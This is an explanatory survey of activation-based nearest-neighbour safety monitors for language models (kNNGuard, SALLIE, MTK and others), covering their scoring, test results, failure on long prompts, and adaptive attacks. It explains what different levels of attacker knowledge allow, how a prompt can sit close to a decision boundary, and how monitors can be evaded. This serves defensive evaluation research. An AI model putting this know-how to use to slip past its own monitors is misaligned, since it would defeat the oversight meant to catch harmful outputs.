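# Adaptive attacks on nearest-neighbour safety monitors that read a language model's activations

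## What is a nearest-neighbour safety monitor, and what would it mean to fool one?

A nearest-neighbour safety monitor screens the prompts people send to a large language model. While the model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers. The monitor compares some of these numbers with stored ones from prompts that its builders have labelled safe or harmful. If enough of the closest matches are labelled harmful, the monitor flags the new prompt, and the operator can block it or pass it to a slower check.

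Companies run monitors because models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this reason for Google DeepMind's monitors on its Gemini models. But some people will try to get around a monitor, and one that catches ordinary harmful prompts may still fail against someone who has studied it. What counts as fooling a nearest-neighbour monitor depends on what it compares and how the vote works.

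### How a prompt becomes a point

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Almost all current models are transformers, the standard architecture for language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A transformer passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's previous vector and, through a mechanism called attention, the vectors of other tokens.

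An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), for example, uses the activation of a prompt's last token at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. This activation has 4,096 numbers, which can be thought of as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. Prompts that the model processes in similar ways tend to give nearby points, and the monitor relies on this. The encoder is the part of a model that turns a prompt into the point used for comparison.

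A prompt of 200 tokens has 200 activations at every layer. The monitors discussed here mostly keep only the last one, because these models process text from left to right and only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. In the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?", the activation at "kill" can't reflect the words "a Python process", which make the question innocent, but the activation at the question mark can.

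This argument is about what the last activation can contain, and only experiments can show whether it does contain the relevant information. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compared the last token with an average over all tokens and found the last token better in three of four settings. On text, averaging caused false alarms on more than 80% of harmless prompts. The last token is a poorer summary of long documents. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) found much weaker detection above 1,000 tokens, partly because a short harmful passage has little effect on a single vector that must also represent thousands of benign words.

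### The bank and the vote

The stored activations and their labels form the exemplar bank. Banks vary widely in size. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, while Azov and colleagues use about 65,000 examples.

To find the nearest exemplars, the monitor needs a measure of distance. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points *a* and *b*:

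d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … ]

Cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors and compares only their directions:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of *a*. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

The choice of distance measure can change which exemplar is nearest. Suppose a new prompt is at (1, 2), and the bank holds one exemplar at (2, 4) and another at (2, 1). By Euclidean distance, (2, 1) is nearest, at 1.41 against 2.24. By cosine distance, (2, 4) is nearest, at 0 against 0.2, because it lies in the same direction as the prompt. Both kNNGuard and SALLIE use cosine distance. Scaling all vectors to length 1 makes the squared Euclidean distance exactly twice the cosine distance, so the two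 measures then rank neighbours identically. This is useful because much of the theory of nearest-neighbour classifiers assumes Euclidean distance.

The monitor then finds the *k* nearest exemplars and computes a risk score, which is the share of them labelled harmful. It flags the prompt if the score is at or above a threshold. With *k* = 5 and a threshold of 0.6, a prompt with four harmful neighbours and one safe one scores 4/5 = 0.8, so the monitor flags it. The prompt would pass only if safe exemplars replaced at least two of the harmful neighbours, lowering the score to 0.4 or less.

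Many monitors give closer neighbours more weight. A common rule, which kNNGuard uses, weights each vote by one divided by the distance, so a single safe exemplar can outvote four harmful ones if the prompt lands close enough to it. Suppose that in the example above the safe neighbour is at distance 0.1 and the four harmful ones are all at 0.4. The safe vote then has weight 10 and each harmful vote has weight 2.5, so the score is 10/20 = 0.5 and the prompt passes, even though its five neighbours are the same as before.

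### Why builders like the method

Building the monitor means running labelled prompts through a model once and saving the resulting activations in a bank, with no training in the usual sense. *kNNGuard* (2026), written by Mindgard, the security company behind the system, reports that a bank of 100 examples took 7.95 seconds to build. A bank of 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same base model (adjusting its weights on labelled data) took 6.97 hours. Changing the policy only requires changing the bank. For example, an operator who decides that a medical chatbot should stop discussing dosages can add some labelled prompts about dosages.

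The monitor needs no training, but someone still has to tune it by choosing *k*, the layers and the threshold. Azov and colleagues used more than 20,000 further labelled prompts for this.

The monitor's decisions are also easy to trace. For every flagged prompt, the operator can read the exemplars used in the vote. If a harmless question about rat poison was flagged because three of its neighbours were mislabelled, the operator can correct those labels. The exemplars explain the decision only partly, because they don't show why the model placed the prompt near them.

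Two alternatives are widely used. A linear probe also works on activations, but it learns one weight per coordinate from labelled examples and computes a weighted sum, w · h + b, where *h* is the activation, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. It flags the prompt when the result exceeds a threshold. Its boundary between safe and harmful is therefore flat, whereas a nearest-neighbour boundary bends around individual exemplars. A separate classifier model is a second language model that judges the text of the prompt. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) rate such models as accurate but resource-intensive to train and hard to adapt. They say earlier activation-based methods need few resources and are flexible, but are less accurate.

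They also differ in running cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of serving a request, while a probe uses activations that the first model already computes. A nearest-neighbour monitor gets the same saving only if its encoder is the model that answers the prompt. Operators can also combine methods. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier.

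### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, and a monitor gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the monitor catches, here 80/100 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 100/10,000 = 1%. Even at that rate, 100 of the 180 flags are false alarms, and the share would be larger in real traffic, where harmful prompts are usually much rarer than in this table. Operators therefore aim for a lower false positive rate. The Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic.

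A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful prompts through, so the two error rates need to be considered together. Researchers often do this by reporting recall at a fixed false positive rate. This is awkward for a plain vote with k = 5 at a single layer, which can produce only six different scores and so allows few distinct thresholds. Weighting the votes, or averaging them over several layers, gives finer scores.

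AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. If two harmful prompts score 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one.

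AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no operator would choose, so a monitor can rank most pairs of harmful and harmless prompts correctly and still miss many harmful ones at the thresholds people use. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) started from a probe with an AUROC of 0.974, which looks nearly perfect, but its new training method still improved recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55%.

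### What counts as fooling the monitor

To fool the monitor, an attacker needs a prompt that still gets the harmful help they want from the model, but whose activation draws mostly safe votes, so that the risk score stays below the threshold. It is easy to meet only one of these conditions. A question about gardening draws safe votes but yields nothing harmful, while the activation of a blunt harmful request lands among the harmful exemplars. Researchers call an activation obfuscated when a monitor scores it as harmless even though the behaviour it accompanies is harmful.

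Studies that check only the monitor's score will overstate the attacker's success, because rewriting a prompt until it looks safe may also stop it from getting a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore grade the answers, counting one as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a marking scheme as the answer of a model without safeguards. They also found that two attacks on an earlier set of classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the attacks suggests that a persistent attacker could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

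How much the two aims conflict probably depends on the encoder. If the monitor uses activations from the model that answers, the attacker needs a prompt that this model processes much like a safe one but answers harmfully. If the encoder is a separate and perhaps smaller model, the attacker only needs a prompt that the two models process differently. In both cases the attacker controls only the text. The robustness radius is the shortest distance a point must move in activation space before the vote changes, and there may be no usable prompt that produces the required movement.

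What the attacker knows also matters, and four levels of knowledge are worth distinguishing:

- **Full bank.** The attacker has the encoder, the exemplars, *k* and the threshold, and can compute the score of any draft prompt privately. The operator sees nothing until the attack arrives.
- **Design only.** The attacker knows the method and the encoder but not the exemplars. An outsider can then assemble a surrogate bank from similar data and hope that it behaves like the hidden one. This is a realistic worry, because published systems often fill their banks from public collections: Ronchetti's safety exemplars come from one public dataset, and the malicious examples of Azov and colleagues come from public attack benchmarks.
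- **Scores returned.** The attacker can submit prompts and see the risk score for each, and so can tell whether a revision helped. A plain vote among five neighbours gives coarse feedback, as many revisions will leave the score unchanged. A distance-weighted vote responds to much smaller movements.
- **Decisions only.** The attacker learns only whether a prompt passed. Even this can be ambiguous in practice, because a refusal may come from the model itself and not from the monitor.

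These levels can overlap. Someone who knows the design may also receive scores, and is then better placed than someone with either advantage alone.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses such knowledge, either by designing the attack with the defence in mind or by adjusting it in response to the defence's outputs. A static test runs the monitor on a fixed set of attacks made without this defence in mind. The set can still include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards and appear in many public collections. But their writers were targeting other systems, often older ones, and had no reason to consider where an activation fell relative to this particular bank.

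The same recall figure therefore means different things in the two settings. In the table above, the monitor missed 20 of 100 harmful prompts when nobody was trying to fool it. An adaptive attacker can start with those 20, or revise one of the other 80 until it gets past the monitor or stops being useful. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes do well on many fixed test sets, report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

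## How do current monitors of this kind work, and what have they been tested against?

Several monitors published in 2025 and 2026 compare a new prompt's activations with those of a bank of labelled examples. They differ in the size of the bank, the layers they use and how they compute a score from the nearest neighbours. kNNGuard (Abdelfattah et al., July 2026) uses a bank of only 100 examples but computes its score in several steps. The other monitors omit or replace some of these steps, so they are easier to understand after kNNGuard.

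### From an activation to a layer's score

Ronchetti, who rebuilt kNNGuard to audit it, sets out its formulas. The builder picks a domain, such as medical questions or general safety, and collects 50 prompts to allow and 50 to reject. A system prompt placed before each one instructs the model to classify it as on-topic or off-topic, so the last token's activation probably reflects the model's preparation for that judgement. Abdelfattah and colleagues describe the system prompt as optional. Using it changes the activations, so the monitor needs a separate pass through the model and loses one advantage of activation monitors, which is that they can reuse the activations from the model's ordinary reply.

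kNNGuard takes the last token's activation at nine evenly spaced layers. At each layer it standardises every coordinate, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that coordinate across the 100 bank examples:

z = (h − μ) / σ

Without standardisation, coordinates with large values would dominate the distance. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in the bank, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt with values of 65 and 0.35 gets standardised values of 1.5 on both, because each value is 1.5 standard deviations above its coordinate's mean.

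The monitor then scales the standardised vector to length 1, computes its cosine distance *d* to every exemplar, and keeps the 13 nearest. With *y* = 1 for a harmful exemplar and 0 for a safe one, the layer's score is

s = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ)

where both sums run over the 13 neighbours.

With three neighbours, one could be harmful at distance 0.2 and two safe at 0.4 and 0.5. Their weights are then 5, 2.5 and 2, and the score is 5/9.5, or about 0.53. An unweighted vote would give 0.33.

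Real weights are probably more even than this. In one of Ronchetti's test sets, the 13 nearest exemplars to a short input were about 0.7 away on average. At that range, a neighbour at 0.65 gets only 15% more weight than one at 0.75, so the weighted vote is close to an unweighted one.

### Combining nine layers and a second vote

The nine layers don't count equally. For each one, kNNGuard computes a Fisher ratio, which measures how well the layer separates the two halves of the bank:

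J = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² / (v₁ + v₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average standardised activations of the harmful and safe exemplars, and v₁ and v₀ are the average squared distances of the exemplars from their own group's average. *J* is large when the groups are far apart and tightly packed. A layer's weight is exp(J) divided by the sum of exp(J) over all nine layers, and the activation score is the weighted average of the layer scores.

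Suppose there are only two layers. The first has J = 0.5 and the score of 0.53 from the example above, and the second has J = 1 and a score of 0.9. The weights are then 0.38 and 0.62, and the activation score is about 0.76. The weights depend only on the bank, so they are the same for every prompt.

kNNGuard also takes a second vote, on sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and here it comes from a small separate model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces 384 numbers and reads at most 256 tokens. The bank prompts have embeddings too, and the monitor scores the new prompt against them with the same weighted vote.

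To combine the activation score s₁ with the embedding score s₂, the monitor treats distance from 0.5 as confidence, so that c₁ = |s₁ − 0.5| and c₂ = |s₂ − 0.5|. If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, it uses the score of the more confident vote and ignores the other. Otherwise it blends them:

s = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂) / (c₁ + c₂)

The activation score of 0.76 has a confidence of 0.26. If the embedding score is 0.20, its confidence is 0.30. The two confidences differ by only 0.04, so the monitor blends the scores and gets 0.46. If the embedding score is 0.10, its confidence is 0.40 and the difference is 0.14, so the monitor ignores the activation score and outputs 0.10.

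### Larger banks, learned distances and ranks

SALLIE, the monitor by Azov and colleagues, uses a much larger bank and a simpler rule. The bank holds about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples. Some are images, because SALLIE is for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. At each layer in a continuous block, SALLIE finds the *k* nearest examples and calculates the fraction that are malicious. It then averages these fractions over the block to get a risk score. Azov and colleagues chose *k* (from 3 to 11), the block and the threshold separately for each model and, within each model, for text and images. In some settings they first compress the activations to between 64 and 512 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

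SALLIE averages over layers, so its score is in effect one large vote. For text on Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, five neighbours at each of 16 layers give 80 votes, and SALLIE flags a prompt when about 52 of them are malicious. The thresholds for images differ widely between models. Five or six malicious votes out of 88 are enough to flag an image on Phi-3.5, while on Gemma 3, a small Google model, it takes about 178 out of 187.

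The large bank of stored examples takes up 3.3 to 10.7 gigabytes, depending on the model, and searching it took 0.3 to 1.7 seconds for an uncompressed image. For comparison, Abdelfattah and colleagues report about 47 milliseconds for a whole kNNGuard decision, although on different hardware and data.

Both monitors measure distance between activations more or less as the model produced them. Representational Contrastive Scoring, which Hua and colleagues proposed in 2025, first trains a small neural network that maps activations into a new space, where safe and malicious examples lie further apart. Azov and colleagues rebuilt its nearest-neighbour variant as a comparison for SALLIE. This variant compares two distances at a single layer and takes no vote:

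s = d₄₀(safe) − d₄₀(malicious)

The first term is the distance to the 40th-nearest safe exemplar, and the second is the distance to the 40th-nearest malicious one. If these are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.3, and a positive score means the prompt is closer to the malicious exemplars. Using the 40th neighbour keeps a handful of mislabelled exemplars from deciding the result. The learned map can also discard differences unrelated to safety, but the monitor now needs training, and its accuracy depends on how well that training works.

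*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK, a detector that uses ranks instead of distances. MTK has a bank of 800 safe and 800 harmful prompts. At every layer, it sorts all 1,600 stored prompts by distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest safe ones. If the ten nearest stored prompts are all safe, the average is 5.5. If five harmful prompts come first and the next ten are safe, the safe prompts hold ranks 6 to 15 and the average is 10.5. Harmful prompts therefore affect the result only by pushing safe ones further down the ranking.

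A model with 32 layers gives a list of 32 such averages, which Zhang and colleagues call a trajectory. They fit an isolation forest to the trajectories of safe prompts. This algorithm measures how easily random splits of the data separate one point from the rest. MTK flags a prompt if its trajectory is unusual enough. Building MTK requires harmful requests for the bank but no examples of jailbreaks.

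The design rests on a pattern Zhang and colleagues found in their data. The activations of jailbreak prompts lay closer to harmful examples at some layers and closer to safe ones at others, with a drift towards the safe ones in deeper layers. If this pattern is general, it matters for every monitor described here, because even jailbreaks written without knowledge of the monitor would fall partway into the safe region, and a vote taken only at a late layer could miss them.

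### Results on fixed test sets

Most of these studies report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 depends heavily on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the test. The monitor in the earlier example caught 80 of 100 harmful prompts and flagged 100 of 10,000 harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 160/280 = 0.57. With the same error rates but only 100 harmless prompts, it would raise one false alarm and its F1 would be 160/181 = 0.88.

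Abdelfattah and colleagues tested kNNGuard in six domains and report an average F1 of 87.4%. In the three topical domains, where the monitor only has to decide whether a prompt is about a subject such as coding or medicine, F1 ranged from 95.3% to 99.3% and false positive rates were at most 0.9%. If the average weights the six domains equally, F1 in the three security domains (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) averages about 77%. Prompt injection means placing instructions in the material a model reads so that it ignores its operator's instructions.

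They compare these results with 82.7% and 79.2% for two fine-tuned Nvidia classifiers, but they scored each classifier only on the domains relevant to it, so the averages cover different prompts. Ronchetti independently checked performance on the general safety task, using newer models as encoders and Aegis 2.0, a public collection of labelled prompts. On short prompts, the complete monitor reached an AUROC of 0.810 with one model and 0.746 with the other. Both scores are well above chance, but a random harmless prompt still outscores a random harmful one about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

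Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE on 1,559 malicious and 1,060 harmless inputs. It reached an F1 of 0.87 on Phi-3.5, 0.84 on Gemma 3 and 0.52 on SmolVLM2, a smaller open model. Because most of the inputs were malicious, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.75. SALLIE beat that baseline by only 0.12 on Phi-3.5 and 0.09 on Gemma 3, and fell below it on SmolVLM2.

The false positive rates also show that a threshold can carry over poorly to new data. Azov and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. On the test set, SALLIE flagged 6% of harmless text with Gemma 3 and 11% of harmless images with Phi-3.5, roughly 60 and 100 times the limit. Most of the images came from two collections with rates of 5% and 9%, but the rate was 37% on a third collection of only 60 images. The text results may still be optimistic, because all 600 harmless test texts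 come from the same benchmark as 10,000 of the harmless examples in the bank, although from separate parts of it.

The misses were just as uneven. The test set includes 140 prompt injections from a collection called Astra, which Azov and colleagues typeset as images in a format that doesn't occur in the bank. SALLIE missed all 140 on Gemma 3 and caught all 140 on Phi-3.5. The bank held the same examples in both cases, but the two models produced different activations for them, and the settings also differed. SALLIE on Gemma 3 caught 99% of another set of visual injections, so the failure isn't apparent from the overall F1 of 0.84.

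Gemma 3's activations contained some evidence of these attacks. The monitor caught 76% of the Astra images when Azov and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens instead of using only the last token's. The very high threshold on Gemma 3 probably also contributed to the failure, since an image needed only about ten safe votes out of 187 to pass.

Azov and colleagues' comparison of SALLIE with Representational Contrastive Scoring shows that an operator might reject the monitor with the higher F1. On Phi-3.5, the older method had an F1 of 0.91 against SALLIE's 0.87, but it flagged 32% of harmless text where SALLIE flagged 0.5%. It was also unstable. Azov and colleagues trained its map three times for each model, changing only the random starting point, and on Gemma 3 its F1 for text was 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. However, they built the competing monitor and used a much larger training set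 than Hua and colleagues had, so the original may behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four open models with prompts from ten jailbreak methods, and its average AUROC on each model was between 0.92 and 0.95. They also tested harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to make a bomb-shaped cake. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, MTK flagged 2% of the alarming-sounding ones and caught 95% of the jailbreaks. A quarter of the safe examples in its bank are of this kind, which should help. But adding such prompts to the training data of seven other detectors helped less, because it often lowered their recall along with their false alarms.

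MTK's recall drops sharply at stricter thresholds. Against one of the ten jailbreak methods, it caught 93% of prompts at a 5% false positive rate, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Anthropic's production system, which flags 0.05% of exchanges, operates at the strict end of this range.

The bank's size and contents also mattered. Increasing it from 200 to 800 examples per class raised MTK's average AUROC on three attacks from 0.838 to 0.938, but increasing it to 1,600 lowered the average to 0.906. When Zhang and colleagues filled the bank from other public collections, the average was 0.880. About a third of the harmful examples in the bank come from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and the jailbreaks in the test are disguised AdvBench requests, although the paper describes the bank and the test prompts as coming from different datasets. This overlap may have improved the main results.

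Some test sets are also too small to measure recall precisely. A 2026 study at Dartmouth had only 14 positive cases in its test set, so each miss lowers recall by seven percentage points. Even if a monitor caught all 14, its true recall could be as low as 77%, at the 95% confidence level. By contrast, SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught all 646 malicious images in its test, which puts its miss rate on similar images below 0.6% at the same confidence level.

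### Long prompts

Ronchetti's audit shows that kNNGuard can fail when nobody is attacking it. The bank in the standard setup contains only short prompts, of up to 256 tokens. Ronchetti kept this bank and tested the monitor on longer and longer inputs from Aegis 2.0. The AUROC of the activation vote alone fell steadily:

| Encoder | Up to 256 tokens | 257 to 1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
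| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.706 | 0.628 | 0.521 |

On the longest prompts, the vote with the Gemma encoder performed close to chance. Performance fell even more steeply on a second task, in which the monitor had to detect answers that a given passage doesn't support. AUROC dropped from above 0.99 on short inputs to 0.598 and 0.513 on long ones.

One reason is that a long text dilutes a short harmful passage. Another is that activations drift as prompts get longer, regardless of topic. On the second task, Ronchetti compared the average activations of the bank's safe examples and new safe inputs. Their cosine similarity (one minus the cosine distance) was 0.84 with Qwen and 0.91 with Gemma for short inputs, but below 0.3 with both models for longer ones.

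Such a drift harms the vote even if long safe and long harmful prompts still differ from each other. Suppose that in two dimensions a short safe prompt is at (0, −1) and a short harmful one is at (0, 1), so they point in opposite directions. If greater length adds 5 to the first coordinate of both, the points become (5, −1) and (5, 1). They are as far apart as before, but their directions differ by only 23 degrees. Cosine distance measures direction, so it now mostly reflects length. Ronchetti's measurements are consistent with this. With Qwen, the average distance to the 13 nearest exemplars rose from 0.71 to 0.87 as inputs got longer, where a distance of 1 means two vectors are at right angles.

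The complete monitor held up better on Aegis, with AUROCs of 0.755 and 0.687 on the longest prompts, because the embedding vote still worked. The embedding model reads only the first 256 tokens, so it always compares short texts. The truncation helped because harmful content ran throughout most of the long test prompts, and the opening was nearly as informative as the rest. On the answer-checking task, the embedding vote was close to chance at every length and couldn't compensate.

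Ronchetti's main fix is a second bank of 100 examples, all longer than 512 tokens. The monitor uses the original bank of short examples for prompts of up to 256 tokens and the second bank for longer prompts. On Aegis prompts of over 1,000 tokens, this raised the average AUROC of the activation vote from 0.554 to 0.722 and that of the complete monitor from 0.721 to 0.886. Results on short prompts stayed the same because those prompts still use the original bank. Mixing short and long examples in a single bank of 100 produced a smaller gain on long prompts and made the monitor worse on short ones.

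To address dilution, a further change scores the activation at every 256th token, instead of only the last, and averages the two highest scores. This raised the activation vote to 0.828 but didn't improve the complete monitor, which reached 0.853 in a version that also used a different embedding model.

With either change, the activation vote still performed poorly on the second task when passages were long, with a best AUROC of 0.607. The answer comes at the end of these inputs, so the earlier activations contain no information about it.

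The repair works because length is easy to measure and the operator knows to look for it. Prompts also differ in language, format and style, and any of these differences might move activations away from the bank in a similar way. Ronchetti tested only two small models and one kind of drift, so we don't know how common the problem is. But if a monitor loses most of its accuracy when prompt length changes for ordinary reasons, there is little reason to expect it to work well when someone changes the prompt on purpose.

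### Tests against an informed attacker

Of these monitors, only MTK has a reported test against an attacker who knows how it works. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights, the detector and the whole bank. They estimate that 17% of attempts on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, two older open models, produced a harmful answer and escaped detection. For four other detectors that inspect a model's internal signals, each facing an attack designed for it, the corresponding averages were 60% on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna.

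Zhang and colleagues calculated these estimates by multiplying the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer by the share that the detector missed. On Llama 2 the shares were 72% and 24%, which gives 17%. This is correct if the detector misses successful and failed attacks equally often, or if the second share counts only successful attacks. Otherwise, the true share of Llama 2 attacks that both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection could be anywhere from 0 to 24%.

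The reported average recall is 85% across 27 variations of the attack on Llama 2. In six of these, the detector caught every prompt, but none of the prompts produced a harmful answer. A real attacker would abandon those variations, so they shouldn't raise the detector's score. Recall was 75% on the variation that most often produced a harmful answer.

More fundamentally, the attacks may have been too weak. They all build on one existing method. Ranks also change in jumps, so the attacker had to use a smooth approximation of the detector's score, and MTK may look stronger than it is partly because the approximation was weak. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may break the assumption behind their detector. Still, their test shows more about MTK than any number of fixed jailbreaks could, because the attacker was trying to defeat this particular detector.

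The other evaluations use static tests, even where the word "adaptive" appears. Abdelfattah and colleagues call kNNGuard adaptive because an operator can update its bank in seconds. Azov and colleagues tuned SALLIE partly on 689 prompts from a collection of adaptive attacks, but the prompts' writers had adapted them to the language models they were attacking, not to SALLIE. According to Azov and colleagues, Hua and colleagues tested Representational Contrastive Scoring on kinds of attack missing from its training data. This is harder than a test on familiar attacks, but the attacker still isn't responding to the monitor.

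The table brings the designs and tests together. The row for Representational Contrastive Scoring describes the version that Azov and colleagues rebuilt.

| Monitor | Bank | *k* | Layers | Test data | Attacker who knew the design or bank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 50 safe, 50 harmful | 13 | 9, evenly spaced | Six domains, including coding, medicine and jailbreaks | None mentioned in the abstract or company summary by Abdelfattah and colleagues |
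| kNNGuard with a second bank | 100 short and 100 long examples | 13 | 9, evenly spaced | Harmful content and unsupported answers, up to 6,459 tokens | No test reported by Ronchetti |
| SALLIE | About 45,000 safe, 20,000 harmful | 3 to 11 | A block of 6 to 17 | 2,619 texts and images | No test reported by Azov and colleagues |
| Representational Contrastive Scoring | Same as SALLIE | 40 | 1 | Same as SALLIE | None mentioned by Azov and colleagues, who describe tests on unfamiliar attacks |
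| MTK | 800 safe, 800 harmful | 10 | All | Ten jailbreak methods on four models | Yes, with full knowledge of both, by Zhang and colleagues |

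## How far must a point move to change a nearest-neighbour vote?

Most of the informed attacks on MTK failed, but other attacks might succeed. Geometry can provide stronger evidence. If a point's robustness radius is 2, no attack that moves it by less than 2 can change the vote. A certificate is a proved lower bound on this radius.

The theory assumes that an attacker can move a point freely in any direction, and it does not establish how far a change in wording can move an activation. It mostly uses Euclidean distance, so it applies to monitors that use cosine distance once their vectors are scaled to length 1.

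### The boundary between two exemplars

Suppose a monitor looks only at the single nearest exemplar (k = 1), and the bank holds one harmful exemplar *a* and one safe exemplar *b*. A new prompt *x* is closer to *a*, so the monitor flags it. The boundary consists of the points *p* that are equally far from both exemplars:

|p − a|² = |p − b|²

Expanding both sides and cancelling |p|² leaves 2p · (b − a) = |b|² − |a|². This equation is linear, so the boundary is flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. It crosses the line from *a* to *b* at a right angle, halfway along. The shortest route from *x* to the boundary therefore runs parallel to that line. Moving *x* a distance *s* in this direction increases the left side of the equation by 2s|a − b|, and solving for *s* gives

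s = (|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / (2|a − b|)

Let *a* = (0, 0), *b* = (4, 0) and *x* = (1, 0). The squared distances from *x* are 9 to *b* and 1 to *a*, so the distance from *x* to the boundary is (9 − 1)/(2 × 4) = 1. This is correct because the boundary is the vertical line through (2, 0).

If *x* is at (1, 3) instead, both squared distances increase by 9 and the shortest distance to the boundary is still 1. But the shortest route no longer points at *b*, and moving *x* straight towards *b* would require a distance of 1.41 to reach the boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that earlier work had looked for the smallest change along such straight lines. This estimate can be too large by any factor, which makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

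The formula also shows that a point can be far from every exemplar and still very close to a boundary. Suppose a prompt is at a cosine distance of 0.65 from its nearest harmful exemplar and 0.75 from its nearest safe one, similar to the distances Ronchetti measured, and the two exemplars are 0.7 apart. For unit vectors, the squared Euclidean distances are twice as large, at 1.3, 1.5 and 1.4. The boundary is then 0.2/(2 × 1.18) = 0.085 away, while the nearest exemplar is 1.14 away. Moving the point by about 7% of the distance to its nearest neighbour would be enough to change which exemplar is nearest.

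### From two exemplars to a full bank

A full bank divides the space into Voronoi cells. Each exemplar's cell contains all the points closer to that exemplar than to any other. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the boundary of a one-neighbour classifier as a union of the faces of these cells.

To change the answer, *x* has to enter the cell of some safe exemplar *b*, which means crossing the boundary between *b* and every harmful exemplar. The formula gives the distance to each of these boundaries, and the largest of them is the least it could cost to reach b's cell. The attacker can choose which safe exemplar to aim for, so the smallest of these costs is a lower bound on the radius:

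radius ≥ min over safe b of [ max over harmful a of (|x − b|² − |x − a|²) / (2|a − b|) ]

Any negative value counts as 0. Wang, Liu and colleagues derive this bound, which takes only a table of distances to compute.

The true radius can be larger because *x* must be past all the boundaries at once. Suppose *x* is at (0, 0), with harmful exemplars at (0, 2) and (0, −2) and a safe one at (4, 0). Each boundary is 1.34 away, but they lie in different directions. The nearest point past both is (1.5, 0), so the radius is 1.5.

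The exact radius is the length of the shortest move into any safe cell. Finding the shortest move into a given cell is a convex quadratic program, because the cell's boundaries are flat and the squared length of the move is a simple convex function. Computers can solve such programs in polynomial time. Each program has a partner problem called its dual. Any feasible solution to the original program is a move into a safe cell, so its length is an upper bound on the radius. Feasible solutions to the duals, one for each safe cell, give a lower bound. When all the programs and their duals are solved to optimality, both bounds equal the exact radius.

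Wang, Liu and colleagues applied the method to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the average exact radius was 1.491. The quick lower bound gave 1.370, which is 8% too low, and moving straight towards a nearby image of another digit gave 1.851, which is 24% too high. Each image could have required about 54,000 quadratic programs, but simple bounds eliminated all but two or three on average. The whole calculation took about three minutes. The monitors' largest bank has a similar number of exemplars, so computing exact radii for k = 1 should be feasible there too, although activations have several times as many coordinates as these images.

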